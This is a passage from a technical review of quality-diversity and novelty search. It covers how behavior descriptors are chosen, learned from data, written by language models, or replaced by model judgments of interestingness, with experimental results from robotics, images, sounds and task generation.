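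On the symmetric gauntlet, the five methods guided by headings found only two solutions in 100 runs. Methods guided by end positions even produced a better collection of heading patterns than those guided by headings did. A high QD-score requires robots that get close to the goal, and searching for new headings did not help them escape the traps.

This can happen even when the map is full. In the small maze, MAP-Elites guided by headings usually scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, but three runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although they filled all 1,024 cells. Many of the robots in those cells just drove around inside the trap near the start.

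To remedy this, the team used both descriptors at once. In the most successful version, a robot gets credit for stopping in a new place, for following a new pattern of headings, and for outperforming robots with similar headings. The corresponding version of MAP-Elites keeps a separate map for each descriptor, picks equal numbers of parents from the two maps, and considers every child for both.

Joining the two descriptors into one list would be simpler, but it would multiply the number of cells. With 1,024 cells per descriptor, two separate maps have 2,048 cells, while a joint map would have more than a million. The team did not test the joint version.

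The most successful combination was among the best methods for QD-score in all three mazes. On the symmetric gauntlet, its final score did not differ significantly from that of local competition guided by end positions (p = 0.163), but it reached high scores sooner. The best methods that used only end positions were better at reaching the goal on that maze. In *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) also propose using several descriptors, so that a search can pursue any kind of variety and still solve hard problems.

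These results come from one type of robot and one pair of descriptors. The team also chose not to correct its statistical tests for the many comparisons, and says the results are not a definitive ranking. The largest differences are still convincing, particularly on the symmetric gauntlet. But the remedy works only if the designer can supply a second, aligned descriptor, which again requires some knowledge of what leads to the goal.

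### Is the descriptor the goal in disguise?

In the gauntlets, the descriptor that worked was the end position, which is exactly the information the fitness function uses. Using headings, which the fitness function ignores, made the search worse than following fitness. This is good evidence that choosing a descriptor is another way of specifying the objective, if the descriptor has to contain whatever the objective depends on.

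A result that Satosi Watanabe called the theorem of the ugly duckling explains why a designer can't avoid this by giving every possible feature equal weight. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* presents a proof and a shorter version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which treats every possible group of objects as a property that its members share.

Take three robots: A stops at the goal, B stops just beside it and C stops in a far corner. They form eight possible groups:

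- the empty group
- A alone, B alone and C alone
- A and B, A and C, B and C
- all three

Any two of A, B and C appear together in exactly two of the eight groups, the group of just those two and the group of all three. The description "stops at the goal or in the far corner" picks out exactly A and C, though that group may seem artificial. So if all properties count equally, A is no more similar to B than to C.

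The same holds for any number of objects. With n objects there are 2ⁿ groups. A group that contains two particular objects may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² groups. A designer therefore cannot use a list of all possible properties to work out which robots are alike. In Watanabe's example, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

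Blumson argues that several well-known ways of shortening the list of properties don't solve the problem, either because the list is still too long or because it becomes so short that no two different things share any property. He prefers to keep the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. In a search, the designer has to decide what "important" means, and the goal is an obvious guide.

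In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's invented color word "grue" as examples of the same dependence on language and logic. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not show which word to use to predict the next emerald's color.

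However, the theorem does not apply directly to novelty search, because a novelty score measures distances instead of counting shared properties. Blumson argues in *Two Conceptions of Similarity* that these two ideas of similarity are logically independent. The example of robots X and Y is more relevant to distances, because doubling one coordinate reversed their ranking. Both arguments show that someone has to choose the features and their weights, but not that the choice has to come from the goal. A designer might pick body height and weight out of curiosity about different body shapes.

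*Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity* (2016) proposes running evolution without defining these dimensions in advance. It compares algorithms that use different measures of diversity, or none, and evaluates their results with several measures. This could make the search depend less on one person's choice of features, but researchers still have to choose how to measure the diversity of the results. A descriptor learned from data also depends on which data the designer provides and on the learning method.

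The main argument on the other side is that a descriptor determines which features count without ranking their values. If the descriptor is the robot's end position, a robot that stops at the goal and one that stops in the opposite corner can be equally novel. If the designer moves the goal, the fitness function has to change but the novelty score stays the same. In a maze divided into 100 regions, the same descriptor would work whichever region contained the goal.

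Kistemaker and Whiteson agree that this is a real difference. The designer of a novelty search needs to know which features affect fitness, but not how. Rewarding the right intermediate steps takes much more detailed knowledge.

The results with distance from the goal as the descriptor support this argument. The search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs with that descriptor and in 39 with the end position, which contains no information about where the goal is. If a descriptor worked only by bringing the objective back, distance from the goal should have worked best, because it measures the objective directly. The end position's advantage therefore came partly from distinguishing places that are equally far from the goal.

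The descriptor also doesn't explain all of novelty search's success. With the same descriptor, the search rarely solved the hard maze after two outer walls were removed, so part of its success came from the task rather than from a hidden objective.

Choosing a useful descriptor commits the search to goals that depend on the features it records, but not to any one of those goals. It is therefore too strong to say that the descriptor is the goal in disguise. A robot's end position, for example, suits goals that involve reaching a place. It would be a poor descriptor if the goal were to visit every room, because robots that took very different routes could stop at the same point.

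Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid shows how a designer who knows more about the goal can speed up the search with a more specific descriptor, though that descriptor will suit fewer other goals. When the descriptor is both coordinates, the goal could be any of the 10,000 squares. The fold that more than halved the average search time is exactly right only for goals on the 100 squares of the diagonal. If the goal were at (99, 0), the same fold would merge it with (0, 99), the square farthest from it.

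The goal also comes back when the designer evaluates a descriptor. Novelty search can run without using the goal, but the designer can't tell whether a descriptor helps reach it without measuring progress toward it. A designer who tries ten descriptors and keeps the one that solves the task has used the objective to select among them, even if none of the runs used it. Reports of success should therefore list the rejected descriptors and count the evaluations used to test them.

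### A checklist for choosing and testing a descriptor

1. Write down what the descriptor is for. If there is a goal, list the quantities that determine whether a candidate has reached it. If the aim is a varied collection, list the differences that its users will care about. These two lists may call for two descriptors.

2. Look for candidates that the descriptor would wrongly merge. In a maze, these might be robots on opposite sides of a wall, or robots that reached the same corridor by different routes. If they would need different changes to make progress, add a feature that separates them.

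3. Look for easy variation that teaches the search nothing, such as driving ever farther into an empty area. Leave out features that allow it, limit their range, or add a minimal criterion that excludes it.

4. Put the features on comparable scales and recalculate some novelty scores with different weights. If small changes reverse many rankings, choose the weights deliberately. Also decide how to describe trials that end early. For their two-legged robot, Lehman and Stanley filled the remaining entries with the position where it fell.

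5. Mutate a sample of candidates and measure how far their offspring move in behavior space. If most offspring stay in their parent's cell, the cells may be too large. This matters most for novelty search with a coarse descriptor, since candidates in the same cell then look identical.

6. Measure the correlations between features in a short trial run. Strongly correlated features may add little, while features that vary independently but have no bearing on the goal or the desired variety can make the search much slower. The star maze is a reason to check by running the search with both the shorter and the longer descriptor.

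7. Run the search several times with fitness alone. *Quality Diversity* suggests that if this solves the task consistently, a single descriptor for the desired variety may be enough. If it does not, run plain novelty search with the descriptor that is supposed to lead toward quality. This should at least do better than fitness alone.

8. If the desired variety does not lead toward quality, keep its descriptor and add an aligned one. Give each descriptor its own archive or map, and compare the combination with each descriptor used alone.

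9. Examine the candidates as well as the score. Check whether filled cells contain working solutions or only different kinds of failure. Where possible, measure quality in a way that the search could not exploit, and test the collection on goals that played no part in choosing the descriptor.

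## Learning the descriptor from data

A designer who follows the checklist still has to know which features matter before the search begins. This is hard for a new robot or an unfamiliar medium, where nobody knows what the candidates can do. Several methods therefore derive the descriptor from recorded data, human answers or a written description of the task. They differ in which decisions they leave to the designer.

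### A universal distance

The most ambitious idea is to do without chosen features altogether. Faustino Gomez (2009), in *Sustaining Diversity Using Behavioral Information Distance*, compared records of agents' behavior using file compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of record x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of records x and y joined together, the normalized compression distance is

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

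Suppose two records compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If the joined record compresses to 130 bytes, the distance is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25, because most of one record repeats the other. If the joined record compresses to 220 bytes, the compressor has found no overlap between the two, and the distance is (220 − 100)/120 = 1.

The formula approximates an ideal distance based on the length of the shortest programs that turn one record into the other. This ideal reflects any similarity a computer program could detect, but no program can calculate it, so the result depends on the compressor. A compressor that looks for repeated strings will recognize a repeated series of moves but may miss its mirror image, and it may treat two almost equal sensor readings as unrelated. The designer still decides what to record, and the formula gives no extra weight to similarities that matter for the task.

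The formula also gives no coordinates, because it only compares records in pairs. This is enough for novelty search, which needs only distances, but a MAP-Elites grid needs a position for each candidate. The methods below produce a short list of numbers for each candidate, which can serve as its coordinates.

### AURORA

*Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) presented AURORA, which compresses a robot's sensor data into a descriptor. It can use either of two standard techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) or an autoencoder. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps the first few. An autoencoder has an encoder network that reduces the data to a few numbers and a decoder network that approximately rebuilds the data from them. Training lowers the reconstruction error, so the encoder learns to keep the information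 that is most useful for rebuilding the data.

The search runs as follows:

1. The program tests random controllers and records the sensor data from each.
2. It trains the encoder (or fits the PCA) on these recordings. The output, two numbers in Cully's experiments, is the descriptor.
3. It runs an ordinary quality-diversity search, using the encoder to describe each new controller.
4. After a set number of batches, it retrains the encoder on the recordings of all stored controllers.
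5. It recalculates every stored descriptor. If two controllers now look alike, it keeps only the better one. It then returns to step 3.

The encoder needs retraining because it is first trained only on the behavior of random controllers. Cully retrained it after 50, 150, 350, 750, 1,550 and 3,150 of 5,000 batches, leaving longer gaps as new behavior became rarer. The archive often shrinks after retraining and then grows again.

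Cully tested AURORA on two simulated tasks, with 20 runs each. In both, an object's path is recorded as 50 points in a plane, or 100 numbers. In the first task, a controller sets the direction and force of a throw. Two numbers, the height and distance of the highest point, fully describe such a path, so they work well as a hand-made descriptor. Cully measured how much each method's collection of throws differed from the one this descriptor produced, with zero for a perfect match. The median was about 0.05 for AURORA with PCA and 0.10 with an autoencoder, compared with 0.69 when the genotype was the descriptor. Using all 100 numbers without compression gave 3.2, because most cells then stood for paths that no projectile could follow.

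In the second task, a robot arm pushes a puck that can bounce off four walls. The score measured how many parts of the arena the puck could reach and how varied its routes to each part were. AURORA with an autoencoder did about as well as a hand-made descriptor, the puck's final position (p = 0.561), and AURORA with PCA did slightly better than both. But the score rewards varied routes, which AURORA's recordings include and the final position does not. The hand-made descriptor spread the final positions more evenly, as it was meant to.

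These results show that AURORA can find varied behavior, but not that it keeps good behavior, because Cully gave every controller the same quality score. Cully's choice to record the object's path rather than, for example, the arm's joint angles was also important, because it meant the recordings contained little except the kind of variety Cully wanted.

When the data combines different kinds of measurement, the units matter again. Suppose a puck's final position varies evenly over 100 centimeters and a gripper's opening varies evenly and independently over 4. The gripper accounts for only 0.16% of the total variance, so PCA will mostly discard it, even if the task depends on gripping. Encoding the gripper would also do little to reduce the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same data.

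Cully describes an earlier method, by Meyerson and colleagues (2016), that avoids this problem by learning which features distinguish successful controllers on a set of training tasks. The learned descriptors outperformed hand-made ones on new mazes. However, someone has to define success for the training tasks, so the method again relies on an explicit goal.

### AutoQD

Being able to reconstruct sensor data does not guarantee that a descriptor captures how an agent behaves. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start instead from the situations an agent gets into and what it does in them. Their method describes a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, through its occupancy measure. This is the probability of each pair of state and action, with later steps counting slightly less:

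ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability of state s and action a at step t), summed over all t

where γ is a number just below 1. If the agent can observe the full state, under standard assumptions each policy has its own occupancy measure and no two policies share one.

An occupancy measure is too large to store, so the program summarizes it with D random features. Feature i of a state and action is

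φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/D) × cos(wᵢ · (s, a) + bᵢ)

The program draws the weights wᵢ and offsets bᵢ at random once, before the search. It then runs each policy several times and averages the features over all steps, again giving later steps less weight. The resulting list of D numbers is called an embedding. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis used 100 features and five runs per policy.

They prove that the distance between two embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the type of features used here, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. The probability that the approximation error exceeds any given size falls exponentially as the numbers of runs and features increase. But with only five runs per policy, the proven bound on this probability is above 1 for every possible error, so it guarantees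 nothing about the experiments. Still, the measured descriptors varied little between runs of the same policy, and using two, five or ten runs made little difference to the results on one task.

The guarantee also applies only to the full embedding. A grid with 100 dimensions would have far too many cells, so the program reduces the embedding to four numbers. It uses a version of PCA that gives better policies more weight, then rescales each number so that most policies fall between −1 and 1. It repeats this process five times during the search as the archive changes. The search algorithm is CMA-MAE.

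Weighting by fitness brings the objective into the descriptor, because variation among good policies influences it more than variation among bad ones. In the one task where Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested the weighting, the average QD-score was the same without it, and the other differences were not significant.

The AutoQD paper compared its method with hand-made descriptors and two versions of AURORA on six simulated robots, using CMA-MAE each time. AURORA's standard version encoded only the final state, and the other encoded the sequence of states. The hand-made descriptors mostly recorded how often each foot touched the ground. The scores below, in units of 10,000, are averages over three runs, calculated after sorting every collection by the hand-made descriptors.

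| Robot | AutoQD | Hand-made | AURORA, final state | AURORA, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.43 | 182.58 | 5.57 | 19.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.78 | 24.91 | 11.35 | 11.38 |
| Hopper | 1.84 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Swimmer | 21.31 | 11.09 | 8.05 | 10.26 |
| Walker2d | 18.36 | 11.39 | 7.71 | 12.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.09 | 1.81 | 3.00 | 3.36 |

AutoQD came first on all six robots, even though the scoring used a rival method's descriptors. The gauntlet mazes gave a similar result. On BipedalWalker, the best robot found with the hand-made descriptors scored 7 points, against 239 for AutoQD, so foot contact seems to have been a poor guide for that search. The AutoQD collection also coped best when Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction or the robot's mass.

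Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also scored each collection by multiplying its average quality by its effective number of different policies. AutoQD lost on two robots by this score, even though the score measured difference with the same kind of embedding that AutoQD uses. On HalfCheetah, many of its policies slid slowly along the ground. On Walker2d, it varied the movements of the lowest joints and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search found these stable movements early and that the descriptor's four numbers then captured mainly variations on them.

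With AutoQD, the designer does not need to know what kind of gait to look for, but still sets the number of dimensions and the scale at which two situations count as similar. The simulator determines which quantities make up the state.

### Asking people which items are alike

Neither recorded data nor visited states show which differences people care about. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, fit a descriptor to answers about similarity. A rater sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the second is, training minimizes

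loss = max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3))

where D is the distance between two items' descriptors and m is a margin. Suppose m is 1, the distance to the second item is 2 and the distance to the third is 2.5. The loss is 0.5, and it falls to zero once the third item is at least one unit farther away than the second.

The descriptor is a weighted combination of features that the program has already extracted from each item, and training adjusts the weights. Random candidates are often poor, so answers about them may not apply to the better candidates found later. The program therefore collects new answers about items in the archive as the search proceeds, updates the descriptor and restarts the search from the current collection.

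Two of the three experiments tested whether the method can recover a known descriptor, such as the position of a robot arm's tip, using simulated raters that always answered according to that descriptor. The table gives QD-scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with the best version of AURORA in each column.

| Task | Descriptor | All candidates found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Known position | 74.8 | 74.8 |
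| | Answers collected throughout | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| | Answers collected once, at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 |
| | AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Maze | Known position | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| | Answers collected throughout | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| | Answers collected once, at the start | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| | AURORA | 40.0 | 22.9 |

Ding and colleagues emphasize the first column of scores, where their method almost matches the known descriptor. But that column includes every candidate from the search, sorted by the known position, which a user who needs this method would not have. The user receives the final archive, and in the maze its score was about half that of the known descriptor and no better than AURORA's.

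The third experiment was a search for varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The answers came from a separate model trained on people's judgments of image similarity. For the prompt "an image of a bear in a national park", the learned descriptor arranged the pictures roughly by the size of the bear and the type of landscape. Across 100 prompts for a single subject, the average distance between pictures was 0.517, compared with 0.405 for a selection of the best random images. The model that supplied the answers also measured these distances, which favors the method.

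A blind study (n = 50) provides better evidence, because people judged the results directly. They found the method's pictures more varied in 66.7% of cases and the random selection in 24.8%. They also preferred the method's pictures by 58.4% to 31.9%. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a second method of this kind and reports that it matched human preferences much better than descriptors learned without human answers.

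The designer no longer has to name the descriptor's features, but must choose the raters, the items they see and the input features from which training builds the descriptor. The question raters answer also doesn't specify in what respect the items should be alike, so with pictures of bears, one rater may compare the bears and another the scenery.

### Descriptors written as code

A language model can write a descriptor from a description of the task. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) gave GPT-4o instructions such as "Grasp the mug" and had it write a success condition, three fitness functions and a set of descriptors.

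The prompts fix the form of the descriptors in advance. One is for four moments in the simulation, such as its end or the first contact with the object. The other is for four "simple and interesting physical quantities", each of which should have two to five numbers. The program measures every quantity at every moment, which gives 16 descriptors.

The model can use only the measurements on a supplied list:

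- the position and orientation of the object and the gripper
- contacts between the robot, the object and the table
- the positions of joints in objects such as drawers

It could not write a descriptor based on grip force, for example. For the mug, it chose the first step, the first contact, the moment the mug leaves the table, and the last step. At each of these, its code records the gripper's position and orientation, the mug's position, and whether the mug touches the gripper or the floor.

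The search keeps a separate map for each descriptor. After short trial runs with the three fitness functions, it continues with the one that produced the most successes. Garrabé and colleagues compared this with two other searches, one using a single hand-written descriptor and the other a single descriptor from the model. Each figure is the number of cells filled by successful movements in a map based on the hand-written descriptor, averaged over five runs.

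| Task | Hand-written descriptor | One model-written descriptor | Model-written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Push a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The full set did best on three tasks, and every method in the table filled the map for the tap. However, the hand-written search had only one descriptor, so the advantage may come from using many descriptors rather than from who wrote them. Garrabé and colleagues did not test a hand-written set, saying there was no established way to design one. When each search used a single descriptor, the model's search did far better than the hand-written one on the mug grasp but worse on the drawer. Results for the full set also varied widely between runs.

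Their explanation is that a descriptor can either describe the variety people want or drive the search toward more successes. The hand-written descriptors mostly described variety, and the researchers expect them to catch up in longer runs. A large set of descriptors is more likely to include both kinds, much as the two descriptors in the gauntlet mazes complemented each other.

This method automates much of the checklist in the previous section and produces code that a person can read. But people still wrote the list of measurements and the rules for movement. The gripper starts within a 20-centimeter cube around the object, closes, and moves in a straight line that never goes down, so no descriptor can produce a skill outside those limits.

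### Different descriptors, different sounds

In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) show how much the result can change when the generator stays the same. They used MAP-Elites to evolve four-second sounds and measured quality by similarity to one reference sound. They described each sound by 96 numbers that summarize the shape of its frequency spectrum and how this shape changes. PCA or an autoencoder reduced the 96 numbers to two, and the program either kept this reduction fixed or relearned it during the search.

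The comparison used two standard audio features chosen by hand, spectral slope and spectral rolloff, which both describe how energy is distributed across frequencies. These features varied a lot and overlapped little in a collection of about 290,000 recorded sounds. Each map had 10,000 cells, and each setting was run five times. Diversity is the average distance between stored sounds, measured in the space of the 96 numbers.

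| Descriptor | Cells filled | Diversity | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, fixed | 75.2% | 0.512 | 0.570 |
| PCA, relearned | 44.4% | 0.514 | 0.425 |
| Autoencoder, fixed | 63.6% | 0.297 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder, relearned | 39.9% | 0.343 | 0.437 |
| Hand-picked features | 88.6% | 0.148 | 0.662 |

The hand-picked features filled the most cells and gave the highest quality scores but the lowest diversity, and Jónsson and colleagues heard noise in the results. They conclude that learned descriptors are better for discovering varied sounds. But the diversity score uses the same numbers that PCA compresses, so it favors PCA.

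When the sounds were sorted by the hand-picked features instead, the collection from fixed PCA filled only 23% of the map, although it had enough sounds to fill about 74%. The search that used those features directly filled 88%. Each approach did well on the differences it had searched for and much worse on the other's.

Sounds found with the autoencoder scored lower on diversity than those found with PCA, but Jónsson and colleagues found them easier to listen to. Without a formal listening test, it is hard to say which collection a musician would prefer. Relearning the descriptor helped less than it had in the robot arm experiment with simulated raters. With PCA, relearning left diversity unchanged and reduced coverage and quality, although the search kept finding new elites for longer.

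Diversity also depended on the quality measure. Under relearned PCA, it rose from 0.514 to 0.801 when the program compared each sound with the 15 most similar sounds in a large collection instead of with one fixed reference. The definition of quality can therefore narrow the search even when the descriptor is learned automatically.

### Whether the new choices are easier

Deciding what to record is usually easier than deciding how to summarize it. A designer can record a puck's whole path without knowing which paths will be useful. This advantage shrinks as the recording includes more irrelevant variation. In a video of the robot, a moving shadow might change more pixels than the robot's fingers do.

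The training loss is harder to choose well, because none of the losses here measures how likely a candidate's descendants are to succeed, which matters when the search has to reach a goal. PCA keeps large differences and an autoencoder keeps those that help reconstruction, so both can discard a small difference that determines whether a robot gets out of a trap.

Raters have an easy task, and a designer can check a fitted descriptor by how well it predicts answers withheld from training. In the robot arm experiment, this accuracy correlated closely with the QD-score. Raters suit collections that people will use, since they judge the variety that users will notice. They are less suitable for finding stepping stones, which may not look promising or even different to a person.

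A prompt is easy to write, and the resulting code is easier to inspect than a learned encoder. If the code measures the wrong moment or omits a contact, the designer can find the mistake before the search starts. With an encoder, a mistake may show up only in the finished collection. Finding it there requires a measure of variety that was not used to train the encoder, such as the human judgments in the image study.

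## Letting people or AI models judge what is interesting

A descriptor measures how much candidates differ, but not whether the difference matters. In the maze without outer walls, robots kept scoring as novel by driving off at slightly different angles. The same problem arises when a program chooses tasks for a learning agent. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is a new task that the agent could learn, but learning it adds almost nothing to what the agent can do.

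Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for measuring how interesting something is have repeatedly failed, because programs find ways to score well on them without producing anything interesting. People can often recognize an interesting task even when they can't define one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the American judge Potter Stewart's remark, "I know it when I see it."

Picbreeder relied on people to judge what was interesting, but human judges are slow and get tired. Fitting a descriptor to people's answers about similarity saves some of their time, but it captures only which items look alike to them, not which ones they would keep. Researchers have therefore tried using interestingness models, usually language or vision-language models, to judge which new candidates are worth keeping.

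### From image classifiers to language models

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented an early version, the Innovation Engine, in 2015. According to Sam Earle and colleagues in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, it used novelty search to evolve pictures. It measured how different two pictures were by the distance between their representations inside a trained image classifier, so what the classifier had learned about images determined which differences mattered.

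A language model can also answer questions about qualities such as mood or genre. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used one in MAP-Elites to write the candidates, rate their quality and identify their features. The search starts from three hand-picked example texts. In each round, the program puts a stored text into a prompt that typically begins "Here is a random example of", and the model writes a similar one.

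The program then prompts the model for a yes or no on whether the text is good or on topic, and calculates the quality score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. It measures the features in the same way. For opinions about eating vegetables, the model chooses between positive and negative. For stories about a spy and a politician, it chooses between romance and horror, and between a happy and a tragic ending. The new text then competes with the elite in its cell, as in ordinary MAP-Elites.

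With the model, the designer doesn't need to write a formula for "romance", but Bradley and colleagues still chose genre and ending as the features. They also had to make the cells narrower toward the ends of the scale by hand, because equal steps in the model's score did not correspond to equal changes in the text.

Bradley and colleagues compared their method with four others, using five runs of 2,000 rounds each. Two of the others generated texts from the original examples, and a third added every new text to its pool of examples without judging it. The fourth kept the 100 texts with the highest quality ratings and ignored variety. The researchers report that their method significantly outperformed these alternatives. The QD-scores came from the same kind of model ratings that had guided the search, so a text the model overrated would also have raised the score. Human readers, who provided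 a more independent check, also found better quality and variety in the method's texts, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's.

### Choosing an agent's next task

OMNI uses a language model to decide which tasks an agent should practice. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and receiving rewards. The program first looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It keeps two running averages of this rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly, and calculates

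learning progress = |f(quick average) − f(slow average)|

where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)). The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as 0.19, but a rise from 80% to 90% counts as only 0.015. Tasks that the agent has just begun to master therefore get most of the practice.

The language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones, based on what the agent already does well. The program multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practices it.

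Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds: Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft; BabyAI, a grid of rooms with objects to find and move; and AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen. The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned when the agent's success rate reached 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

| World | Random tasks | Learning progress only | Learning progress and model |
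|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which tasks were interesting. They took 15 tasks from the game and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. With the language model, the agent learned 82 of the 105 achievable tasks, including many of the boring ones that it rarely practiced.

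The prompt had already given GPT-3 much of this definition. In one of its three worked examples, collecting two or three pieces of wood was not interesting for an agent that could already collect wood. The BabyAI prompt likewise included examples in which new combinations of familiar actions were boring. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did about as well as an oracle, a judge built to sort the tasks correctly. This shows that it could apply the experimenters' idea of what is interesting, but not that it would have judged the same way without the prompt's explanation. It also handled two other kinds of boring task in Crafter: combinations of interesting tasks, and the same task under another name.

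The kitchen prompt contained no such examples. GPT-4 proposed new tasks itself and wrote conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. The two comparison methods drew tasks at random, and most of those were too difficult. GPT-4's advantage may therefore come largely from proposing tasks that a beginner could manage, whether or not they were interesting.

### Writing the tasks as code

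OMNI's tasks had to take place in a world that somebody had already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds as well:

1. The program picks a task at random from an archive of earlier tasks and retrieves the ones most similar to it, both those the agent learned and those it failed.
2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
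3. A model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code sets up the world, defines the reward and decides when a trial ends. If it does not run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. A second prompt compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and asks whether it is interestingly new. If the answer is no, the program discards it.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from the skills of an agent that learned a similar one.
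6. More generated code checks whether the agent succeeded. A learned task joins the archive. After a failure, the model revises the task, and if the agent keeps failing, the program stores it as a failed task.

In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

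To measure what the judge contributed, Faldor and colleagues removed the request for interesting tasks from the second step and skipped the fourth. They then placed the tasks from each version on a two-dimensional map based on their text and code. The full system's tasks covered significantly more of the map (p < 0.05). This result is suggestive at best, because each version had only three runs, and if each run counts as one observation, an exact version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.05.

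Over five runs with training, the full system also did better on a second measure, the number of tasks that the agent eventually learns and that a language model rates as interesting. This measure clearly favors a system that was designed to request interesting tasks. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the second prompt rejected only one of 23 tasks, which suggests that most of the effect came from the wording of the first prompt. They also asked 50 people to watch the agents and judge whether they had completed their tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting. These judgments matched the program's in 72.7% of cases.

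AI models have since begun to judge research ideas as well. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) mentions The AI Scientist, a 2024 system in which a language model judges its own research ideas, and systems from 2026 that use critic agents to assess mathematical conjectures.

### Picbreeder with models in place of people

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models choose which pictures to breed. People had already bred thousands of pictures under nearly the same rules, so the models' pictures could be compared with theirs.

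Each session begins with 100 pictures from the shared archive: 20 of the top-rated, 20 of the best new ones, 20 that others have continued most often, 20 of the latest and 20 at random. The model continues from one of these or starts from scratch. It then picks parents from 15 pictures in each of 20 generations, and can switch color on or off and change the strength of mutation. At the end it publishes one picture with a title. A copy of the model with no memory of earlier sessions rates pictures from one to five.

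Unlike the original site, the experiment used a fixed session length. When the models could publish whenever they liked, they did so almost at once and often submitted several versions of the same picture. The prompt was also more specific than the paper's description of agents "without explicit objectives". It included a goal that people on Picbreeder were not given: "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects."

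Earle and colleagues varied three ingredients, one at a time:

- **Random choices.** With a set probability, the program replaced the model's selection with a random one.
- **Memory.** The model saw between zero and 20 of its previous steps in the session. The standard setting was one.
- **Personalities.** Each session drew a trait from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000 that another language model had written, such as "You act like a weary soldier marching towards a destination."

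Each setting was run six times, for 2,000 sessions per run, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recall measures how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 common objects, using a model that compares pictures with words. For visual coverage, the program picks 100 pictures that are as different as possible and measures how far the rest of the archive extends around them. Semantic coverage does the same with captions written by a model. Tree balance is higher when new pictures descend from many different pictures rather than a few.

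| Setting | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
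| Memory of all 20 steps | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

In the standard setting, the model's archive contained more recognizable objects than random selection produced, but it was hardly more varied. It held dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone because the models kept continuing from the same few pictures, as the low tree balance shows. Making some choices at random made the archive more varied but the pictures less sharp.

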